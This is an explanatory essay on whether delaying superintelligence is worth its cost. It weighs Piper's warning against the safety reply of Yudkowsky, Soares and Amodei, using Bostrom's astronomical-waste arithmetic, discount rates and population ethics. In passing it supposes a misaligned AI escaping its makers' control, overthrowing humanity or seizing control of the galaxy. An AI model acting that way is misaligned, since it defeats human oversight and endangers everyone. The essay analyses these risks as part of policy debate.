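# Benefits deferred or forfeited: the safety reply to warnings about the cost of delaying AI

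## What does the reply say, and which warning does it answer?

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Those who want it soon expect it to cure diseases, slow ageing and make poor countries rich. Others fear that its makers would lose control of it and that everyone could die as a result, and since 2023 some of them have called on companies and governments to slow down or stop. Opponents of slowing down often answer with the cost-of-delay warning, which says that if the benefits of AI arrive later, people it could have saved will already have died. The standard reply from safety advocates is that delay only postpones the benefits, while a catastrophe would destroy them for good, so the slower and safer route is better even for people who badly want them.

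### The warning

The warning carries most weight when it comes from someone who does not use it to argue for speed, as in Kelsey Piper's *The costs of caution* (2023). Piper, a journalist, wrote the piece for Planned Obsolescence, the blog she shared with the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra. She thought then that AI development should ideally go a lot slower. But Josh Cason had asked on Twitter what supporters of a moratorium would tell terminally ill people who might not live until Christmas, and Piper thought his objection deserved a full hearing.

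Piper begins by noting that about 150,000 people die every day, and that sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths. Five million families a year lose a child under five. Hundreds of millions of people live in extreme poverty, and billions more have far too little money to live as they would like. She adds that better substitutes for meat might spare the tens of billions of animals on factory farms.

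Piper argues that a shortage of people holds back progress on these problems. Tens of thousands of scientists and engineers work on vaccines, cancer, ageing, energy and crops, and each field has dozens of useful questions that nobody has time to take up. If AI systems learn to do this work as well as human experts, and soon afterwards better, the computing power used to train such a system would also be enough to run a very large number of copies of it. Piper therefore imagines hundreds of millions of superhuman biomedical researchers in place of tens of thousands of human ones, which is more than a thousand times the present effort. She argues that someone who had expected a cure for cancer around 2200 should then see a good chance of one within years of such systems arriving. She thinks even this may be too cautious, because people who first encountered electricity might have valued it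 as a cheaper torch and would not have foreseen the vacuum cleaner or the aeroplane.

Readers of the essay soon pointed to clinical trials and factories as bottlenecks, which means a thousand times as many researchers need not produce a thousand times as many cures. The warning would still matter even if these bottlenecks greatly reduced the benefits. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people die each year. If AI-driven medicine would eventually prevent only a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would still mean more than five million deaths that could have been prevented.

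Piper had a personal reason to want speed: her grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought that hastening advanced AI might be their best chance of living more than a few years longer. She still favoured slowing down, because the risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe seemed to her too high. She added in a footnote that this judgement assumed little progress on building such systems safely, and that most of her hope lay in people taking more time to learn how. She also criticised advocates of caution on her own side who asked why anyone would risk the world for trivial toys. She replied that the fears and the hopes rest on the same belief, that AI could come to do everything people do and much more, so anyone who finds the danger credible on that ground has little room to call the benefits trivial.

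### The reply

The best-known version of the reply comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their book's core claim is that if anyone builds superhuman AI, humanity will lose control of it by default. In the book's online supplement, they answer common objections, and one page, *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, deals with the cost of delay.

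Yudkowsky and Soares take the benefits seriously. Yudkowsky spent several years trying to bring AI about as fast as possible, until he concluded that alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, would not happen automatically. Both men say they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. They object that the warning presents a choice between gambling on AI now and never having its benefits, and they call this "now or never" a false dichotomy. In their view, the real choice is between rushing ahead, which kills everyone, and taking the time to do the job properly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is far more confident than they are that AI can be built safely, yet he connects risk and benefit in the same way. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he explained that he dwells on the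 risks because they are "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future.

The argument needs one term of art. An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Extinction is the clearest case, though a world locked for ever into some miserable condition would also qualify. (The borders of the concept are disputed: Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys rival definitions, some in terms of lost expected value and some in terms of lost potential.) With that in hand, the reply runs:

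1. The benefits of superintelligence remain available after a delay.
2. After an existential catastrophe, nobody can ever have them.
3. Some delays lower the chance of an existential catastrophe, because people use the time to make the technology safer.
4. So a delay of that kind is worth what it costs.

The conclusion does not follow until someone says how large the cost is. Let V stand for everything at stake in a successful transition to superintelligence, and suppose that a catastrophe leaves nothing of it. Let D be the part of V that a given delay takes away even if all goes well afterwards. Let r be the amount by which the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe, and q the chance that the later attempt succeeds. Launching now then has an expected value of (q − r) × V, and waiting has an expected value of q × (V − D). Waiting comes out ahead exactly when

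r × V > q × D.

Put this way, the difference between postponing and losing for ever matters only because it makes D look small beside V. Nick Bostrom argued in a 2003 paper that, on certain assumptions, D is a very small fraction of V. If so, even a tiny reduction in risk justifies a long wait. If D is a large fraction of V, a delay is justified only if it makes AI a good deal safer.

The claim that delay lowers the risk also depends on how people use the time. This is central to Amodei's argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly. He takes the warning seriously. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, he survived an early-stage cancer that no doctor could have treated fifty years ago, and his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. But he also believes that "an extra year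 or two" spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the failures that matter. He compares alignment work on those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, but thinks the models of 2026 give researchers plenty to learn from.

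In a sequel two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. The risk, he wrote, depends on what AI developers and the societies that govern AI choose to do. This supports the safety reply, since a fixed risk would give nobody a reason to wait. But he also called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first. His view that a year or two would help is an executive's judgement about research that has yet to happen, and his preferred remedy would let his own company keep building AI. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the same form of argument but draw a far more drastic conclusion, because they put the present risk close to certainty.

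That premise is among their most open to challenge. A reviewer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the book's central thesis unproven. The thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. The reviewer doubted that Yudkowsky and Soares had settled any of these questions, or perhaps could. A weaker form of the reply can survive this criticism, because it requires only that waiting lower the risk by enough. A fall from one chance in ten to one in twenty might be enough, depending on how much people would lose by waiting and who would lose it.

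### People who die in the meantime

Calling "now or never" a false dichotomy is a good answer to someone who thinks humanity must have superintelligence now or go without it forever, but a poor one to Cason, because it really is now or never for the patient he had in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares recognize this and discuss it in a long footnote.

They grant that smarter-than-human AI could conquer cancer, heart disease and the diseases of ageing much sooner than people could alone, and that delaying it would therefore lead to more deaths, "if it weren't for the fact that superintelligence kills exactly the same people." They argue that the sick and the old have better chances if humanity backs off from building it. Ordinary biomedical research can continue, including work on gene therapy and cancer vaccines, which they say scientists have only begun to exploit. Narrow AI built for particular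 medical tasks can speed up this research without anyone building a general intelligence that surpasses people. Those who die too soon can have their brains preserved in the hope that later medicine will revive them. They reason that an AI that could offer immortality could almost surely restore a person from a well-preserved brain.

The first of these points depends on the probability of disaster. If a rushed superintelligence is nearly certain to kill everyone, a dying patient loses almost nothing by waiting. If the chance is one in ten, the rush would save her nine times out of ten. The suggestion about ordinary research and narrow AI answers Piper's argument, which depended on a thousandfold increase in research effort, only to the extent that existing methods could deliver a comparable gain in time for today's patients. Brain preservation is the most interesting of the proposals because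 it would make the reply literally true for individuals. A preserved patient would receive her benefits later, just as humanity would. But nobody has ever revived a person after brain preservation, and it could help only those who choose it and can get it.

Yudkowsky and Soares add in the footnote that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families and countrymen for a possible cure, and nobody has asked the families either. They speak harshly of people who would gamble with everyone's life to win immortality for themselves, and give them the same advice, to sign up for brain preservation. They accept that a reader who doesn't believe a rogue superintelligence would kill everyone disagrees with them about the facts. They reserve the charge of madness for people who accept that it probably would and want to go ahead anyway, which they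 compare to jumping off a cliff because the altitude is uncomfortable.

### Deferred for whom?

Bostrom, whose 2003 paper made delay look like a small loss, has since considered it from the standpoint of people alive now. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. One could equally maintain, he writes, that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies," because ageing and disease will kill us within a few decades, at a rate he puts at 170,000 deaths a day. Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom compares it to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. She might do well to wait for a more skilful surgeon, but each month of waiting carries its own risk of a fatal heart attack. He also points out that Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration, although they seem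 to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay. Most adults now living would die before a sixty-year delay ended, even though for humanity it would only be a postponement.

The reply is ambiguous because the benefits are deferred for humanity but forfeited by each person who dies before they come. Which description matters more depends on how one judges outcomes. A LessWrong essay on the same choice, *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease*, says the answer depends enormously on how much one cares about people who do not exist yet.

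On the impersonal view, it is good in itself to bring worthwhile lives into existence, whoever lives them. Extinction is then terrible both because of the deaths it involves and because it prevents all the lives that would have followed. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. Someone who never exists misses nothing, so the absence of future generations wrongs or harms no one. Some person-affecting views also count future people, but the version at issue in the dispute over delay counts mainly the people now alive.

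Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in what we do now. It is separate from the impersonal view, though people often hold both. A person could believe that future lives matter and still not be a longtermist, because nobody can tell how present actions will affect those lives. *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection. It argues that in debates over housing rules, medical procedures or going to war, hardly anyone would accept devastating costs in the coming decades for the sake of a forecast about the very distant future, and that it is odd to treat AI differently.

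A small example shows how much the choice of view matters. An island has 1,000 inhabitants, and illness kills eight of them a year, roughly the world's present death rate. The island's chemists have a drug that would end death from illness, but releasing it today carries a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. Ten more years of work would cut that chance to 5 per cent.

If we count only the thousand people now on the island, releasing the drug today means 100 expected deaths. Waiting means 80 deaths from illness and then a 5 per cent chance of losing the remaining 920, which adds 46 expected deaths and brings the total to 126. The islanders do better to go ahead. This result depends on the figures, and a person-affecting view does not always favour haste. If ten years of work brought the risk down to 1 per cent, waiting would mean about 89 expected deaths and would be the better choice.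 If the drug were 95 per cent likely to kill everyone today and 50 per cent likely in ten years, which is closer to how Yudkowsky and Soares see superintelligence, waiting would mean 540 expected deaths instead of 950, so the islanders should wait even if they give no weight to their descendants.

Suppose the risks are again 10 per cent today and 5 per cent after waiting, and that 10,000 descendants will live good lives on the island if its people survive. On the impersonal view their lives count too, so releasing the drug today has an expected loss of 1,000 descendants, and waiting has an expected loss of 500. With the expected deaths among the thousand people now living, the totals are 1,100 lives for releasing the drug today and 626 for waiting. The island should therefore wait, although the prospects of its living people have not changed. With a million descendants, the 80 people who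 die of illness during the ten-year wait would hardly affect the totals.

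## Why does delay look cheap when all future people count?

Once a million descendants were counted, the islanders who died of illness during the wait hardly affected the totals. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) did a similar calculation for humanity spreading to the stars. The essay *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* calls this paper the intellectual foundation of the view it attacks. Bostrom was writing about technology in general rather than AI, and he started from the same worry as people who now warn about the cost of delay. His subtitle is "The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development", and in the first half of the paper he seems to argue for haste.

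### Counting the lives

Bostrom observes that stars are now heating places where nobody lives, and that energy an advanced civilisation could have used is being lost for good. He asks how many worthwhile lives that energy could have supported. Milan Ćirković had already estimated, from the rate at which entropy increases, that our part of the universe loses the potential for at least 10^46 human lives in every century that people fail to settle it. Bostrom thinks this is too high for a lower bound, because it assumes that people could use all the lost energy and no known technology comes remotely close to that, so he bases his own estimate on the number of stars.

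The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains 10^13 stars on Bostrom's rough figure. Suppose that a civilisation equipped each star with a computer the size of a planet. Bostrom cites an unpublished manuscript for the estimate that such a computer could perform 10^42 operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17 or fewer, and he thinks that convincingly simulating a person's surroundings would not add much. Each star could then support 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^25 simulated minds, and the whole supercluster 10^38 at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay forfeits the potential for 10^38 lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is around 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which Bostrom gives as roughly 10^29.

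Many people doubt that a simulated mind would be a person, so he repeats the count for biological humans. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 of them, and every second of delay would mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives.

The two results differ by a factor of about 10^15, and each rests on guesses about engineering that nobody has attempted. Bostrom says the exact numbers don't matter so long as they are huge. He could have made them far larger by counting stars beyond the supercluster. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the region a civilisation starting from Earth could ever affect contains between 10^21 and 10^23 stars, at least a hundred million times the number in the supercluster. Bostrom kept to the smaller region partly because it is less certain that nobody else will have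 settled more distant regions first.

The cost-of-delay warning looks very modest beside these figures. On the cautious count, a year of delay forfeits about 10^21 potential lives, roughly eighteen trillion times the number of people who die in a year. Bostrom accepts that anyone who brought settlement forward by a single second would in effect create more than ten trillion lives that would otherwise never have existed, and that few charities could compete with that.

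He adds that one need not be a utilitarian, someone who judges actions by the total well-being they produce, to be troubled by the waste. It is enough to think that a good life counts for no less because many others exist or because it comes later. These conditions can be relaxed slightly. Someone who values variety, and thinks the ten-trillionth life adds less of it than the first, can still agree as long as a significant part of what they value keeps growing with the number of lives.

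### The turn from speed to safety

Bostrom concludes, however, that the chance that settlement happens at all matters far more than its date. A catastrophe that prevents settlement would lose all the lives that settlement would have made possible, whereas a delay loses only the lives that people would have lived during it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. He estimates that, to a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

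He doesn't show his working, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that a settled supercluster supports good lives at a steady rate of v per year, and that this can go on for T years, until a date set by physics that nobody can change. The total is v × T. A delay of d years takes d years out of this total, at a cost of v × d. Lowering the chance of catastrophe by r saves, on average, r × v × T. The gain and the loss balance when

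d = r × T.

If r is one percentage point and T is a billion years, d is 10 million years. The "over" is there because galaxies should last several times longer than a billion years.

The rate v cancels out, so the break-even delay is the same whether each star supports simulated minds or only human bodies, and whether there are 10^13 stars or 10^23. A bigger future increases the loss from delay and the loss from extinction in the same proportion, which is why rough guesses are enough for Bostrom's argument.

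A year's delay to AI seems minor because the people who live through it notice only the small difference between one year's medicine and wealth and the next's. The loss to the impersonal total is much larger. *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024) graphs quality of life over time as a generally rising curve, on which a burst of faster progress leaves every kind of progress a year ahead of where it would have been. Delay moves the curve the other way, so everything happens a year later. If the end date is fixed, the year lost is one of the best, at the peak of the curve, which is why a year of delay is valued at v, the rate for a fully settled supercluster.

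Even at that price, delay is cheap. Take a ten-year pause that lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent. On the cautious count, the pause costs about 10^22 potential lives. The future as a whole holds 10^21 lives a year for a billion years, or 10^30, and a thousandth of that is 10^27. The reduction in risk is worth about a hundred thousand times what the pause costs. By this route Bostrom reaches his advice that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". (People who count only those now alive face a real trade-off between speed and safety, as he says in the same paper.)

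In Bostrom's paper, "astronomical waste" means the value lost through delay, but some later writers use it for what humanity would lose by going extinct. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, an encyclopaedia entry on a site for effective altruists, gives several examples. A reader who meets the phrase in an argument for caution has to check which loss the author means, because Bostrom raised the loss from delay only to show that something else outweighs it.

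### How much delay a percentage point buys

Bostrom's figure is one case of a general rule. In the earlier comparison, waiting was better than launching now when r × V > q × D. Write a for the annual loss from delay, the share of V, the total at stake, that disappears with each year of postponement. For delays that remove only a small share of the total, D is a × d × V, and waiting is better whenever

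d < r ÷ (q × a).

The exchange rate is the delay worth accepting to cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. If the remaining risk is small, the later attempt's chance of success, q, is close to 1 and can be left out, so the rate is one percentage point divided by the annual loss. If the annual loss is one part in a billion, the rate is 10 million years. If the remaining risk is large, the rate is higher. When the later attempt has only an even chance of success, the rate is 20 million years, because the postponed benefits had only an even chance of arriving.

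If the annual loss were 1 per cent, cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify only one year of delay. The result therefore depends on the annual loss being very small, and two later authors tried to estimate its size.

Paul Christiano's blog post *Astronomical waste* (2013), which shares Bostrom's title, uses the age of the universe rather than detailed astronomy to estimate how much is lost each year. The universe has existed for more than ten billion years, and nearly all of it is still there to use. If natural processes had been destroying its usefulness at 1 per cent a year, or even a millionth a year, almost nothing would remain. So we should not expect the loss to be much more than one part in ten billion a year. According to the EA Forum's entry, which follows Christiano's argument, what astronomers know about the expansion of space and the burning out of stars fits this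 estimate.

The entry then compares the two losses over ten years. Delay loses perhaps a billionth of all attainable value, while a 0.1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe during the same decade means an expected loss of a thousandth, a million times as much.

By Christiano's rule of thumb, the natural loss would be fast only if we were living at a very unusual moment, but he doesn't measure it. Ord does, for the part of the loss that comes from cosmic expansion. Space is expanding, and according to the standard model of cosmology the expansion is accelerating, so distant galaxies recede until nothing sent from here, even at the speed of light, could ever reach them. Ord calls the region we can still influence the affectable universe. It is a sphere whose radius is now 16.5 billion light years, measured by where the galaxies are today, and it contains about 20 billion galaxies.

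Each year this radius shrinks by about one light year. A sphere that loses a small fraction of its radius loses three times that fraction of its volume, so the yearly loss is about three parts in 16.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. This loss is large in absolute terms, at three galaxies a year or thousands of stars every second, but it is a tiny share of the total. A civilisation that delayed for a million years would lose 0.02 per cent of the galaxies it could have reached, and losing 1 per cent would take 50 million years. The share lost becomes large only over far longer delays, reaching about 20 per cent after a billion years and about 80 per cent after ten billion. After 150 billion years our descendants could reach only the 55 galaxies of our own group, which gravity holds together.

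These proportions hardly change for slower spacecraft, down to about 2 per cent of the speed of light. A fleet limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as one travelling at light speed, but it would lose nearly the same share of it each year. Ord warns that the standard model is not settled science, and that the analysis would need to be redone if expansion does not keep accelerating.

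Ord concludes that a year's wait would be worth it if it improved our chance of reaching the launch date by one part in 5 billion. He had made a similar argument in *The Precipice* (Ord 2020), his book on existential risk, where he considered whether humanity should adopt "a grand strategy of haste" because galaxies are receding. He answered that it should not, because the relative loss is what matters.

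The following table puts the three estimates through the rule.

| Source | Annual loss from delay | Delay worth one percentage point less risk | Cut in risk that justifies a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (implied) | 1 in 1 billion | 10 million years | 1 in 100 million |
| Ord | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years | 1 in 500 million |
| Christiano | 1 in 10 billion | 100 million years | 1 in 1 billion |

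Bostrom's figure measures lost time, a year out of the billion or more that galaxies last, while Ord's measures the galaxies that move out of reach during the delay. Ord expects the smallest stars to burn for trillions of years, and he thinks that most of the lives a civilisation could support would come after the galaxies have drifted out of one another's reach. If he is right, a lost year matters less than Bostrom's figure suggests, and the lost galaxies account for more of the total loss. Ord's figure is also about twice the ceiling that Christiano proposed, which shows how rough that ceiling was. These differences do not change the conclusion. The highest and lowest of the three figures differ by a factor of ten, and the annual loss would have to be many thousands of times larger than any of them for the conclusion to fail.

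Amodei wants an extra year or two for work on alignment. On Bostrom's figure, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than two in a billion. Hardly anyone who takes the danger seriously would doubt that two years of careful work could do that.

But the same arithmetic counts just as heavily against a delay that raises the risk. If waiting two years raised it by one chance in a million, perhaps because a more reckless government developed the technology first, the expected harm would be five hundred times greater than the loss from the delay itself. Someone who accepts the impersonal argument should therefore care very little about how long a pause lasts and a great deal about whether it makes the outcome safer. The 2003 paper doesn't address whether a pause would do that, since Bostrom assumed a reduction in risk and asked what it was worth.

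### Where we end up

Nick Beckstead, also a philosopher, accepts that the far future matters most but thinks Bostrom's conclusion is too narrow, because safety is not the only thing that might matter more than speed. *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (Beckstead 2013) distinguishes three ways of doing good. Some good deeds have what he calls proximate benefits, which are ordinary and fairly predictable, as when a doctor cures a child's blindness. Some also speed up development, as when the cured child grows up and helps her country's economy grow a little sooner. Others change the world's trajectory, the path it follows over the very long run.

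If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so a little later, so he mostly gave the world electric light sooner. By contrast, the men who wrote the United States Constitution could easily have written a different one, and theirs is hard to change and still shapes what the government does. On this scheme, an existential catastrophe is the most extreme change of trajectory possible. The benefits cited in the cost-of-delay warning, such as earlier cures and earlier wealth, are proximate benefits and gains in speed. Christiano (2013), in *How useful is “Progress”?*, similarly argued that faster progress gets us to the same destination sooner.

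Beckstead finds it somewhat plausible, as Bostrom argues, that proximate benefits and speed matter less in themselves than avoiding catastrophe, but he objects to the last step of Bostrom's argument. Bostrom reasons that the future is astronomically valuable, so humanity's long-term potential matters most, and that some of our actions noticeably reduce existential risk. He concludes that we should choose actions mainly by their effect on that risk. Beckstead replies that this would follow only if reducing existential risk were the most effective way of improving the far future, and it may not be. Preventing extinction matters more than improving social norms so that the whole future goes a millionth better, but the improvement might be much easier to bring about. He therefore proposes judging actions by their effect on humanity's trajectory as a whole. He thinks this favours broad efforts,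 such as better education, science and politics, more than advocates of existential-risk work usually allow, though he still regards targeted work on particular risks as promising.

Beckstead sent Bostrom the draft and printed his reply. Bostrom pointed out that a permanent slide into some radically bad state already counts as an existential catastrophe. He also suggested that many good enough civilisations might, given time, approach the same best course, in which case small early differences would fade. Beckstead agreed that this was a key question. If advanced civilisations could settle into a wide range of lasting states, some better than others, avoiding catastrophe is only part of what matters. Neither claimed to know whether civilisations would converge.

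If Beckstead is right, a delay can be worthwhile even if it makes no one safer. Making the whole future a millionth better would justify a thousand years of delay by Bostrom's estimate of the annual loss, and five thousand years by Ord's. A delay can also do harm without causing a catastrophe. Suppose that a ten-year ban on advanced AI required a surveillance system that governments never dismantled, and that this made everything afterwards a millionth worse. Even if the ban made AI safe, the lasting damage would be a hundred times the loss from the ten-year delay, by Bostrom's estimate.

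## Which premises about the future does the result need?

Bostrom's conclusion that one percentage point of safety is worth ten million years of delay holds only if the annual loss from delay is as small as he assumed. His calculation assumes that possible people count as much as actual ones, that their welfare counts in full however late it comes, and that a civilisation that survives the arrival of dangerous technology then lasts for about a billion years. It also assumes that nobody can change the date when that civilisation ends, and that a catastrophe would leave nothing of value behind. Philosophers and economists have disputed all of these assumptions. If some of them fail, the delay worth accepting falls from ten million years to ten years or even one. If the end date can move, on the other hand, nothing may be lost by delaying.

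### Creating happy people

Nearly all the lives in Bostrom's count belong to people who will exist only if others create them, so a critic can resist his conclusion by denying that creating them is good in itself. A common slogan for this person-affecting position is that we should make people happy but may be neutral about making happy people. Rhys Southan notes in his *Summary* of the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's paper *Staking our future* that it remains controversial whether adding good lives to the population is good in itself.

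In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) argue that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, and they think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings is at least 10^24. But they concede that on a person-affecting approach, extinction is "in itself at worst neutral". Living people still have a stake, because those a catastrophe kills lose something. But if only that stake counts, V is no more than what living people stand to gain, and nearly one in a hundred of them die each year, so the exchange rate falls from ten million years to something like one year.

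Neutrality about creating people also has a counterintuitive implication, which philosophers call the non-identity problem. Suppose that a government can bury nuclear waste cheaply at a site that will leak in three hundred years. The choice of site slightly changes who moves where, who meets whom and when they have children, so nobody alive three centuries later would have existed if the government had chosen a safer site. The leak makes many of them ill, though their lives are still worth living. None of them is worse off because of the choice, since they would not otherwise have been born. On a strict person-affecting view, there is therefore nothing wrong with choosing the cheap site, but almost everyone thinks there is.

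Some defenders of the person-affecting approach loosen it by moving from a narrow view to a wide one. A narrow view compares each person only with themselves, while a wide view pairs the members of one possible population with the members of another and compares their welfare pair by pair, so it can condemn the leaking site. In *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* (2024), Elliott Thornley argues that narrow views must accept one of three unwelcome conclusions in one variant of the non-identity problem, and that wide views face the same kind of choice in another. He infers that governments should probably do more to reduce the risk of extinction this century.

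This is a drawback rather than a refutation, because the impersonal view has a well-known drawback too. If every good life adds to the total, then a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a much smaller one whose lives are superb. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Bostrom's argument adds up lives in the same way, so people who find Parfit's conclusion hard to accept have some reason to hesitate over 10^38 simulated minds.

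Greaves and MacAskill have a second answer, for some AI catastrophes other than extinction. Suppose that a dictator uses superintelligence to rule forever, or that an AI system takes control and fills the galaxy with other thinking machines. A huge population will exist whether or not this happens, but its members' lives may be better or worse. Greaves and MacAskill argue that this difference matters on any plausible view of population ethics. Their answer does little to support Yudkowsky and Soares, who warn that everyone will die, unless the machines that replace us count as the future population.

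Others appeal to doubt about which moral theory is right. Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), observes that if we weigh moral theories by their probability, as we weigh ordinary possibilities, the astronomical numbers outweigh everything else. On Bostrom's cautious count the future holds about 10^30 lives. If someone gives the impersonal view only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and measures both views in lives, a hundredth of that count is still far more than the eight billion people now living, so the exchange rate remains close to ten million years. Tarsney reports that philosophers disagree about whether to handle moral doubt this way. Anyone who does will follow the theory with the biggest numbers on nearly every question, however unlikely they think that theory is.

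The lives must also be good. Greaves and MacAskill cite writers who suspect that civilisation will contain more misery than happiness. If those writers are right, v is negative, so in Bostrom's comparison preventing extinction does harm and delaying the settlement of space does good. People who want AI sooner and people who want it later don't usually argue from that premise.

### Time discounting

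Time discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes, even if it is certain to come. Greaves and MacAskill call a rate of zero "near-essential" to their argument and say that even a modest positive rate would defeat it. Such a rate would undermine Bostrom's exchange rate just as much.

Suppose welfare t years from now has a weight of e^(−ρt), where ρ is the discount rate. A civilisation that produces v a year for ever then has a total value of v ÷ ρ. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, this is 100 years' worth of v, and everything after the first five centuries contributes less than 1 per cent of it. If the benefits arrive d years late, the total is multiplied by e^(−ρd), so a short delay loses a fraction of about ρ × d. The annual loss from delay is now roughly the discount rate, so at 1 per cent, reducing risk by one percentage point would make up for about one year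 of delay.

The result is the same whether a civilisation expands through the galaxy or stays at home. Delay pushes every stage of the expansion back by the same number of years, so every stage loses the same fraction of its value.

The result is sensitive to the discount rate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of faster science against the new dangers it brings. On its assumptions, a discount rate of 0.05 per cent a year values the future at about 19,000 years of the present population's welfare, while a rate of 1.4 per cent values it at only 95 years. Reducing risk by one percentage point justifies twenty years of delay at the lower rate, but less than nine months at the higher one.

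Defenders of a zero rate say that calendar dates have no moral importance. At 1 per cent a year, one death today outweighs about 20,000 deaths in a thousand years' time. By the same rule, a peasant in 1026 could have regarded his own death as worse than the deaths of 20,000 people alive today. Greaves and MacAskill say that moral philosophers almost universally reject this kind of discounting and that many economists do too, though in a 2018 survey they cite, only 38 per cent of academic economists with expertise in the subject agreed with a zero rate.

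A better objection than discounting lives by date is that people may owe more to their contemporaries than to strangers in the distant future, just as parents owe more to their own children than to other people's. Greaves and MacAskill mention philosophers who have developed such views, but they doubt that these views justify enough discounting to matter. The arithmetic supports their doubt if the views simply give extra weight to people now living. Even if each living person counted as much as a thousand future people, the eight billion alive today would count as fewer than 10^13 future lives, a tiny fraction of 10^30. A discount rate has a much stronger effect because it compounds every year.

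Even with a discount rate of 1 per cent, a two-year pause is justified if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about two percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at one in ten, and believes that two more years of work could halve it, should still wait. But at that rate it no longer follows that almost any reduction in risk justifies almost any delay.

### How long civilisation lasts

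Even without discounting, the long future can also shrink if something is likely to destroy civilisation fairly soon. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that believing the risk of existential catastrophe is very high undermines the belief, often held by the same people, that reducing it is astronomically valuable.

He starts with a simple model from Ord. Every century humanity survives is worth the same amount, v, and every century carries the same chance, x, of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v × (1 − x) ÷ x. The future is worth four centuries of human life if x is 20 per cent, and nearly a thousand if x is 0.1 per cent.

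If people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks alone, their chance of surviving the century rises by f × x. Surviving it is worth v ÷ x, the value of this century plus everything that may follow. The reduction is therefore worth f × v, whatever the size of x. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20 per cent to 10 per cent or from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Removing this century's risk completely is worth only one century.

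Lowering a 20 per cent risk by one percentage point cuts it by a twentieth, and on this model that is worth roughly five years of human life. If humanity faces a constant annual extinction risk of 0.1 per cent, it can expect to last a thousand more years, and the same one-point reduction justifies about ten years of delay.

Thorstad considers the case where later centuries are worth more than ours. If value grows with the square of time, a one-tenth cut in a 20 per cent risk is worth 4.5 centuries instead of a tenth of a century, and with a risk of 0.2 per cent per century it is worth nearly 50,000. Growth therefore greatly raises the value of preventing a catastrophe, but it doesn't change the exchange rate between delay and risk. A persistent risk shrinks later benefits just as a discount rate does, so whatever the shape of the growth, delaying it by a year loses a fraction of its value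 equal to the yearly risk.

#### Whether the danger passes

Ord and others answer that we live in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils: new technology has given humanity the power to destroy itself before it has learned to handle that power, but the risk will fall to a very low level if people survive the next few centuries. Thorstad agrees that this would restore the astronomical stakes, provided that the perilous period is short and the safety afterwards nearly complete. If the risk is 20 per cent per century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent per century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth sixteen centuries of life. If the danger lasts for fifty centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century. Thorstad compares a patient who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same chance every day for a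 year. The first should do everything possible to get through the weekend, while the second will almost certainly die whatever she does and might as well enjoy the time she has.

Thorstad thinks the reasons for expecting safety are thin. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad asks how much any particular kind of wisdom, such as greater unity among nations, could help. India and China each contain more than 15 per cent of the world's people, so a world government would answer to fewer than seven times as many people as either does. Thorstad allows for a factor of twenty, but even that would make preventing extinction only twenty times as important to such a government, far less than the hypothesis needs.

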